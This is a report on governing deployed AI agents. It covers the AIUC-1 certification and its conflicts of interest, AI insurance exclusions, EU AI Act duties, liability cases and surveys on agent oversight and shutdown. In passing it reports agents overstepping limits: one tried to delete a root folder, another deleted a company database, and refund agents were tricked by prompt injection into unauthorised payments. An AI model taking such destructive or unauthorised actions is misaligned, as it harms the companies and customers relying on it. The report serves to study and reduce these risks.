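But waiting also has a drawback: companies are already using agents and will make up their own rules in the meantime. A group can settle some requirements now and leave others open. Few people expect to regret giving each agent its own identity or keeping logs out of its reach, but a fixed pass mark on a particular attack test could be out of date within months. FINOS deals with this by publishing new versions. A group could also give each requirement an expiry date, so that it lapses unless somebody shows that it still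 works.

The complaint that there are too many documents is fair. A bank in Singapore that wants to use an agent could reasonably consult the MAS guidelines, the three MindForge documents, SAFR and IMDA's national framework before it looks at anything from NIST or OWASP. The documents use different terms for similar safeguards, and a small team could spend weeks comparing them instead of fixing the agent's permissions.

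FINOS maps version 2.0 of its framework to seven others, so a bank that has already limited an agent's access can see which requirements in those frameworks cover the same subject. However, requirements on the same subject can differ. One framework might require a log of every payment and another a log that nobody can alter, and a retailer that met the first requirement wouldn't necessarily meet the second. A useful mapping would therefore list the differences as well as the matches.

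The retailer can also save effort by starting from one document and adding only what its own risks require. If it joins a group, it should urge the group to do the same. Another 24 retailers probably don't need a new general framework for AI agents, but they could use a tested set of fraudulent refund requests.

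## What makes deployers follow a shared standard?

Voluntary standards carry no penalties, so a retailer could help write a standard for refund agents and then ignore it. Whether companies follow a standard depends largely on what their customers, insurers and courts expect, and certification lets a company show all three what it has done. In late 2026 the strongest pressure probably comes from customers, because many insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks and the EU has postponed its main duties on deployers.

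### Purchasing contracts

A large company can make a standard effectively compulsory for its suppliers by refusing to buy from those that don't meet it. Sigman (2026) writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that corporate buyers increasingly ask about AI governance when they choose vendors. Sigman's employer, Schellman, audits agents and so benefits from such demands, but buyers make similar demands about insurance. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, business customers routinely refuse suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant insurance.

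The retailer may have this kind of power over the supplier of its agent, but it has little over the company that trained the underlying model. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other leading developers offer similar terms. Suppose the retailer pays $50,000 a year for a model, and a fault in the model allows the $600,000 fraud described earlier (both figures are invented). The retailer could recover only $50,000, even if everyone agreed the developer was to blame. If it had bought a finished agent instead, the supplier would face the same cap and probably pass it on to the retailer.

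The large developers protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims over discrimination, defamation or fraud. Even very large companies accept terms they would refuse from any other vendor, because there are so few of these developers. Buyers can expect little compensation if an agent causes harm, so they need good evidence about the agent before they sign.

### What AIUC-1 certifies

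AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in San Francisco, introduced it in 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that the company had raised $15 million and planned to offer standards, audits and insurance together. The July 2026 version, which the company attached to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, has 51 requirements in six domains:

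| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data according to its task |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test its resistance to prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful and off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop tool calls that exceed the agent's authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
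| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyber attacks |

Some requirements are optional, including one to flag risky outputs for human review.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lists itself, Stanford, MIT, the research organisation MITRE, the law firm Orrick, Google Cloud and Cisco among the standard's technical contributors. Sensiba, an auditing firm, says that more than 250 security leaders from large companies support the standard.

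Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman:

1. The company chooses which agent to certify, usually starting with the riskiest.
2. AIUC compares the agent's safeguards with the standard and helps the company fix what is missing.
3. AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks and checks for false answers, leaked data and unsafe tool calls.
4. An outside auditor examines the evidence. Sensiba says this includes the live system's code, settings and logs.

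AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. It also accredits the auditors, which include Schellman and the British standards company BSI (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). A certificate lasts 12 months, but Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that it stays valid only if the technical tests are repeated at least every three months. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) found no published procedure or grace period for an agent that fails one of these tests.

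The certificate covers a specified agent, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI. AIUC illustrates the assessment with the example of an unauthorised refund. The auditor would check which tools the agent may use, whether software limits the size or number of its payments, and whether every tool call is recorded. A separate test would try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval counts as a supplementary safeguard, so an agent can be certified without a human approval step.

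A supplier's certificate doesn't cover the retailer's changes. Suppose the supplier certified its agent with a $50 refund limit and no access to email, and the retailer then raises the limit to $2,000 and connects the customer mailbox. The supplier can still truthfully advertise its certificate, but nobody has tested the agent the retailer now runs. AIUC likewise argues in its submission that a provider's certificate can't show that a customer has configured and controlled a system properly.

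Zeltser, a security executive, adds in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. The retailer could write both into its contract, along with a right to leave if the certificate lapses.

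### How STAR for AI differs

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, runs the STAR Registry, a public list on which providers of cloud and AI services document their security and privacy controls. The part for AI services, STAR for AI, draws on the alliance's own catalogue of AI controls. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It helps buyers compare providers, whereas AIUC-1 tests a particular agent by attacking it.

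Since June 2026, companies in the registry that hold an AIUC-1 certificate have been able to display its mark on their entry, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The retailer could use the registry to draw up a shortlist and then read the test reports for the agents on it. It shouldn't count the mark in the registry as separate evidence, because the mark is based on the same assessment as the certificate and the alliance helped to develop AIUC-1.

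### The first policy

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company to get insurance based on an AIUC-1 certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulations modelled on real failures, including prompt injection and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers data leakage and financial losses from hallucinations, and is backed by traditional insurers.

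The policy applies to agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. A retailer using one of these agents should ask whether it could make a claim itself or would have to recover its losses from ElevenLabs. Insurtech Insights doesn't give the policy's limit, price or exclusions, or say how many of the simulations the agents passed.

Even a perfect result would be hard to interpret, because these tests aren't a random sample of customers' requests. If an agent passed 5,000 tests that were, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.06%, or fewer than six failures a month in the refund queue. Mindgard points out that the total includes many variations on the same attacks, and that a voice agent and an agent that runs code face very different threats.

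### Should one company write the standard and sell the insurance?

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that pass. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. A strict certifier risks losing customers, and AIUC would also lose potential insurance sales. AIUC also helps companies fix their agents before it tests them, so its testers may have to judge their colleagues' advice. Vendors choose their own auditors, who also want repeat business.

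AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when certified agents fail. That would set AIUC apart from the rating agencies, which didn't have to compensate investors when a highly rated bond defaulted. But Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says AIUC isn't a licensed insurer and instead earns commission for designing and pricing the policies, while a licensed insurer pays the claims. AIUC may also earn a bonus when claims are low. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has its own interest in how companies test agents.

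As an invented example, suppose AIUC earned a 15% commission on $10 million of premiums, plus a 5% bonus in years with few claims. If claims reached $30 million, the insurer would lose $21.5 million. AIUC would miss a $500,000 bonus but keep its $1.5 million commission. The insurer would probably stop working with AIUC after such a year, which would hurt AIUC far more than losing the bonus.

The founders' reply is therefore partly right. AIUC has good reason to avoid certifying agents that would produce many claims soon. It has much less reason to worry about certified companies that don't buy insurance, or about harms that rarely lead to claims, such as a customer wrongly refused $60. The risk of a rare disaster is also a weak deterrent, because AIUC may collect fees and commission for years before one happens.

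Insurers that risk their own money don't always insist on safety. According to CSIS, a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, and that their security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes better precedents, mainly anaesthesia in the United States, where malpractice insurers and doctors pooled confidential claims to find out what was going wrong. Insurers then cut premiums by 15–25% for those who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, although the pooled claims were only one of the causes.

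AIUC could answer much of the objection by publishing how often certified agents lead to insurance claims and by letting insurers commission their own tests. In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on too few assessors could create "correlated false confidence".

### What an insurer needs to know

To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often an agent fails, what a failure costs, how much work the agent does and which safeguards limit the damage. In a made-up example, half of all retailers have a 0.5% chance each month of a $60,000 fraud, and the other half have a 6% chance. Their expected losses are $3,600 and $43,200 a year. An insurer that can't tell the two groups apart faces what economists call adverse selection. If it charged everyone the average, $23,400, the low-risk retailers would refuse to pay so much, and the remaining customers would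 cost it, on average, almost twice what they paid.

Loss records are too sparse to solve the problem. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, often years after the event. Trout and colleagues add that agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results instead of crashing. Companies keep detailed logs private, and insurers often withhold their claims data because it may help them set better prices than their competitors. The data also goes out of date quickly, since last year's claims came from older models doing different work.

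Losses vary enormously. CSIS notes that false AI output cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and led to a $110 million defamation claim against Google. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but warn that the data are noisy. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more costly, so a falling rate wouldn't necessarily make insurance cheaper.

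More than 30 people contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, including staff from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, but AIUC led the work and would benefit from a larger market for agent insurance. The paper proposes using test results and records of actual use in place of the missing claims history. Insurers would use this data to estimate expected losses, adjust the estimate for the agent's design, safeguards and industry, and add a charge for the risk of many claims at once.

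That last charge matters because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. It expects to pay $1 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will usually pay about ten claims and very rarely more than 20. If all the customers use one model and fail together, it will pay nothing in most years, but has a 1% chance each year of owing $100 million. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year. (These figures are also invented.)

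Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the model's developer, at least for now. This could leave a serious gap in a deployer's cover. If the retailer claimed for the refunds that its agent split after the model update, the insurer could blame the model and refuse to pay, while the retailer could argue that the loss happened because it had set no limit on each order's total. Neither could easily prove its case without good logs and help from the supplier.

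### Which policies exclude AI losses?

Most insurance for agents is still "silent": the policy neither mentions AI losses nor excludes them. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent as of March 2026. An insurer may pay a claim under a silent policy, but the retailer might not find out whether it will until it makes one.

Insurers are now removing it. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for US general liability policies on 1 January 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers applied to use AI exclusions during the year, and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. The exclusions apply to three main types of policy:

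- Commercial general liability, which covers injury and damage to other people and their property.
- Errors and omissions, which covers mistakes in professional work.
- Directors and officers, which covers claims against a company's managers.

Insurers' wordings on AI differ widely. W.R. Berkley has proposed one that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the retailer could lose its cover just because a customer alleges that AI was used. AIG obtained approval for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. Other policies still cover AI losses, but only up to a small part of their overall limit. The organisation that writes the standard wordings confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

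Specialist policies are an alternative. Munich Re pays if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. The insurance agency Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover and AIUC up to $50 million, which would be ample for the refund agent but might be too low for a bank. Some policies also exclude the companies most likely to need them. For example, AXA XL's extension for generative AI covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not those that use someone else's service.

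Before renewing its insurance, the retailer should ask in writing whether each policy covers a payment its agent makes by mistake, a payment a fraudster tricks the agent into making, and a leaked address. Standard liability policies generally don't cover stolen money, so the retailer would need a separate crime policy for that. A cyber policy that defines "user" as only employees and contractors may not cover what an agent does.

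### Legal duties on deployers

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. If they find a serious risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when the system makes or helps to make certain decisions about them.

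These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but CSIS reports that an amending law, made six days before that date, postponed the high-risk rules. Standalone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. The list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Ordinary shop refunds aren't on it, so Article 26 probably wouldn't cover the refund agent even after the rules take effect. The Act's transparency rules started in August 2026 and require providers to design such agents so that customers know they are dealing with AI.

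Osmond and Jego argue that the Act's separation of providers from deployers does not work when one company does both jobs, such as a retailer that builds its own agent around an open model. Article 25 partly addresses this by treating as a provider any deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. Courts must still decide who pays when the harm comes from the combination of model, loop and permissions. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

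Financial supervisors have published plenty of guidance on agents but few binding rules. In the United States, SR 26-2 excludes agents and the OCC's November framework adds no requirements. Singapore's guidelines start to apply in October 2027. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, consulted in June 2026 on practices such as giving agents minimal access, controlling their transactions and having ways to switch them off, but it can't impose these practices on banks.

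Existing laws still apply when an agent does the work. For example, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to manage the risks of their technology suppliers and report major incidents since January 2025. A retailer owes a customer any refund that consumer law requires, even if its agent has refused it.

### Can a company blame its agent?

In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his flight, though the airline's policy didn't allow this. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also found that Air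 Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. But the reasoning would be at least as strong for an agent permitted to make payments.

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The retailer could still argue that its agent didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

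### How a voluntary standard becomes the measure of reasonable care

A customer who sues for negligence usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Reasonable care is hard to define for agents. CSIS reports that claimants in the United Kingdom usually have to prove negligence against a standard of care that the AI industry hasn't yet settled. A published standard can help to define reasonable care, even if the defendant never agreed to follow it.

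Suppose the refund agent emails a customer's address to her violent former partner, who had impersonated her. She sues, and her lawyer asks an expert what a careful retailer would have done. The expert points out that AIUC-1, Singapore's framework and the cyber security agencies all recommend giving an agent access only to the data its task requires. The retailer had let the agent open every customer's record and email anyone. It has to explain why it didn't follow this advice, and the court has to decide whether following it would have prevented the leak.

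Following a standard helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee success. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A retailer could lose even if its agent met every requirement of a standard, for instance if it knew about a cheap fix for a fault and did nothing.

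Insurance contracts can give deployers a reason to follow a standard before the courts do. Trout and colleagues propose making payouts depend on whether the customer has kept up the practices in a standard. A retailer that let its quarterly tests lapse could then lose its cover, even though no law required the tests.

Governments can also write private standards into law. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with electrical fires. They used its safety mark to decide whether to insure equipment, and the mark later appeared in legislation. Private bodies write US fire codes, which become binding when state and local governments adopt them.

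Connecticut has created a similar scheme for AI, a pilot in which the state may approve up to five private organisations to certify AI systems, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A Californian bill that would have given certified developers a shield from liability failed this session.

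AI Frontiers objects that developers in such schemes typically choose and pay their own certifiers, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers' money is at risk. The objection is stronger here than for ordinary purchasing. A buyer misled by a lenient certificate can test the agent or find another supplier, but an injured customer had no say in choosing the certifier and could lose her compensation because of the certificate. Connecticut's approach limits this danger because a court can still examine what the company actually did.

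The retailer will also have good reasons to depart from some recommendations, such as the Berkeley profile's rule that a person approve every outgoing message. It should write down its reasons when it makes each of these decisions, because an explanation written after a lawsuit begins will be much less convincing.

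## Do organisations follow these practices, and do the practices reduce harm?

Organisations only partly follow these practices. Nearly all large US companies have an AI policy, but surveys suggest that many companies can't list their agents and few have tested how to stop one. It is less clear whether the practices reduce harm. Some individual safeguards work in tests, but there appears to be no published study comparing incidents or losses at organisations that adopted a framework for agents with those at organisations that didn't.

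### How developers choose which risks to fix

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents, seven of them for customer support. Each developer first chose three principles that worried them most, such as privacy or reliability, and rated the related risks. In an hour-long interview, they then did three things:

1. They described a recent team discussion of a risk under each principle.
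2. They ranked five risks that they had rated as relevant, and explained the order.
3. They took one risk that their team had tried to reduce, and drew a diagram of its causes, its consequences and the measures against each.

Nineteen developers worried about inaccuracy, more than about any other risk, partly because one error can spoil later steps. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information. One developer's security team had caught an agent trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level folder that contains all the others.

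When ranking risks, developers put threats to the product first: poor performance by the agent (14 developers), loss of users (13), failures in live use (12) and breaches of regulations (11). They paid much less attention to wider effects such as job losses and users' privacy, although the finding on privacy is less clear because so many had mentioned leaks. One developer ranked the exposure of personal data highly because clients kept asking about it, so privacy may get attention mainly when it affects sales. If so, suppliers could easily neglect wrongly refused refunds, because the shoppers who lose out aren't their clients.

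The most common obstacle was engineering work, with 22 developers saying that safeguards took too much of it. Twelve said safeguards made the agent less useful, and 15 described risks that they felt were someone else's responsibility. For example, one team's agent relied on another team's tool that had a security flaw, but the other team didn't consider the flaw a priority. IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software at the time, though the researchers didn't assess how well these covered agents.

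Many of the safeguards that developers did use, such as replacing free planning with a fixed workflow, made their products less agentic. Lee and colleagues see a conflict here, since companies add autonomy to make a product useful and then remove it to make the product safe. The conflict is stronger for a coding agent than for the refund agent, which loses little usefulness if it can refund only the original card. Seventeen developers also worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because the safeguards themselves relied on AI models, which is another reason to put payment limits in ordinary software.

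All 35 developers worked at one company and had already tried to reduce agents' risks, so developers elsewhere may do less. The counts include only people who raised a subject, and others might have agreed if asked. The interviews also provide little information about retailers and other companies that buy the agents they use.

### How common are the main practices?

Surveys cover more companies, but worrying results would help most of their sponsors sell their products or services. ISACA (2026), a professional association, offers AI credentials, Rubrik (2026) sells security software, and EY (2026) and Deloitte sell advice on governance. The EY figures come from a summary by Neely (2026), *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, and the Deloitte results appear in GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. The table paraphrases each survey's questions.

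| Practice | Result | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about | 418 IT and security professionals | Cloud Security Alliance, paid by Token Security |
| Inventory | 23% had full visibility of their agents | More than 1,600 IT and security leaders | Rubrik |
| Inventory | 26% couldn't detect unauthorised agents | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | Neely, on EY's survey |
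| Named owner | 20% didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm | More than 3,400 people in audit, security and related work | ISACA |
| Monitoring | 21% had a mature governance model for agents | 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries | GRC Report, on Deloitte's survey |
| Stopping | 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident | As for named owner | ISACA |
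| Stopping | 12% had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly | As for named owner | ISACA |

The figure for monitoring measures it only indirectly. Deloitte gives real-time monitoring as one example of mature governance, along with audit trails and clear limits on what agents may decide, so a company could have good monitoring and still not call its governance mature.

ISACA asked about AI systems in general, so its results cover chatbots and other tools that take no actions. An auditor who doesn't know how quickly the company could stop a system may also have a colleague who does. But in an emergency it matters who knows, and IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39% of ISACA's respondents didn't know whether a documented shutdown process existed.

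Another 32% thought they could halt a system within an hour. With refunds limited to $18,000 a day, the retailer could probably tolerate that delay. PocketOS, whose agent deleted its database in nine seconds, needed an automatic way to stop it. In a survey by the security vendor Salt Security, only 17.5% of companies could interrupt agents automatically, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says*.

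Responsibility for agents' access to other systems is also unclear. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a survey in which security, development, engineering and IT teams shared this responsibility, and some organisations could not identify an owner. Shared or generic accounts were the most common way to give agents access, at 43%.

Companies don't always follow their own AI governance. In EY's survey, 98% of companies had a formal AI policy. But among those piloting or deploying agents, about half hadn't updated their governance to cover agents, and 47% admitted bypassing governance at some point to launch on time.

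### Why do the surveys disagree?

Small differences in the wording of a survey question can produce very different results. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that 68% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey claimed strong visibility of their agents. In Rubrik's survey, only 23% claimed full visibility. A security manager who knows about most of the company's agents could truthfully claim strong visibility but not full visibility.

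In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents claimed strong visibility and 82% had discovered unknown agents, so at least half must have done both. Some of them were probably overconfident. Others may have found the unknown agents because they were looking properly, which would be a good sign.

Leaders' confidence in their controls is a poor guide to whether those controls work. The software vendor AvePoint surveyed 750 enterprise leaders with Osterman Research. Of those who felt "very confident" of preventing unauthorised AI access to data, 72% had suffered such an incident in the past year, according to IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents*. It is more useful to ask about specific events, such as whether anyone has tested the shutdown process.

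Estimates of autonomy differ for a similar reason. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. More than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 13% ran their agents fully autonomously, according to The Paypers. A refund agent that pays small claims on its own and sends large ones to a clerk would count as autonomous in the first survey but not in the second.

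The two main figures for incidents, 65% from the Cloud Security Alliance and 36% from EY, measure different things. The Cloud Security Alliance asked IT and security staff about any agent-related incident in the past year. EY asked senior decision-makers about AI incidents with material negative effects, which leaves out minor faults that only technical staff would notice.

Even surveys that ask similar questions can get different results. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems after only automated checks, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Companies may have become more cautious after the Hugging Face break-in, but the surveys may also have reached different kinds of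 companies.

### Is there evidence that frameworks reduce harm?

The closest study, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), examined reports of 480 AI incidents rather than companies that had adopted a framework. It searched the reports for signs of practices that the EU AI Act, NIST's AI RMF and European data protection law call for. An organisation's own monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

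That gap is much weaker evidence than it looks. Mumtaz and colleagues judged monitoring partly by how an incident came to light, so incidents that monitoring had detected were bound to score well. They also measured whether reports mentioned a practice, not how much harm occurred. They themselves warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that incidents fixed internally often never become public.

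IBM's annual breach report draws on a study of 602 organisations, all of which had suffered data breaches (*AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026). *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches* (Joos, 2026) reports that 92% of those with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for AI. This figure would not be evidence that better controls help if inadequate controls were equally common among companies without an incident.

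Comparing surveys does not reliably show whether AI governance policies reduce harm. According to ComplexDiscovery (2026), 68% of the breached organisations in IBM's survey had no such policy, compared with 2% of the companies in EY's. But EY surveyed only very large US public companies, which tend to have formal policies on most things, and many of them had still suffered serious AI incidents.

Some evidence is about financial results rather than harm. In an earlier survey of 975 executives, EY (2025) found that companies with real-time monitoring of AI were 65% more likely to see improved cost savings. Monitoring might save money, or companies already doing well might be better able to afford it.

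EY's 2026 result on pre-launch checks is more encouraging. Among companies that put AI through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions. Fixing a fault before launch keeps it from hurting customers, but EY didn't measure how many incidents the reviews prevented.

### What Cyber Essentials can and can't show

Cyber security has an older scheme with better data. The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to certify that organisations have basic protections, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, against common attacks. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. In a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, a UK minister put the difference at 92% and said the government could now "prove"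 that the scheme improves security.

The claims data can't prove that certification reduces harm, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had one in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Certified organisations told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very probably have adopted the same protections anyway.

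An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones a 10% chance, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 10% of uncertified ones are, the claim rates will be 1.9% and 9.1%. Certified companies would make 79% fewer claims even though the certificate had no effect.

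Some evidence suggests that the real certificate improves security. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's protections dealt with 99% of the internet-based weaknesses tested. Some companies also certify because they have to, and 35% of those surveyed gave government contracts as their main reason. The UK's cyber security agency, the NCSC, describes a wealth management company that asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to get the stricter, independently tested version of the certificate. Security incidents then fell by around 80%. The partners' own carefulness is a weaker explanation for this fall because the company asked all of them to certify, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much incidents would have fallen anyway.

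Cyber Essentials therefore probably reduces claims, but by an unknown amount. Even if that amount were known, it would be a poor guide to the effect of agent frameworks, because the scheme checks a short list of technical measures, while most agent frameworks cover much more and leave the details to each company.

### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would choose at random which companies adopt a framework first, so that careful companies would be about equally common in both groups. It could work like this:

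1. An insurer recruits retailers that use refund agents and want help adopting the same framework.
2. It picks half of them at random and pays for that help now. The other half carry on as they are and get the same help a year later.
3. Outside reviewers look for incidents at every company in the same way, without knowing which group it belongs to. They check payment records, complaints and a sample of trajectories.
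4. After a year, researchers compare how many companies in each group had a serious incident. They also compare losses and wrongly refused claims per million requests.

The outside reviewers are essential because companies that adopt a framework will probably monitor their agents better, and would therefore report more incidents themselves.

Suppose 10% of retailers without the framework have a serious incident in a year, and the framework cuts that to 5%. The study would need about 870 retailers, half of them using the framework, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

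Some retailers would accept the help but change very little. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) tested NIST's AI RMF on hard cases in consumer lending and found that the framework's value depended partly on whether its users had the authority to influence decisions. The researchers should therefore check what each retailer changed. They should still compare the original groups, because dropping the retailers that did nothing would leave mostly careful ones in the first group. If 30% of that group did nothing, the study would need more than 1,900 retailers.

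The 24 retailers in the earlier example would be far too few, though they would be enough for studying common mistakes, since each handles thousands of requests a month. Even the largest version of the study would provide little information about very rare disasters. If one retailer in 1,000 suffered a ruinous fraud each year, the study would probably include only one or two such cases.
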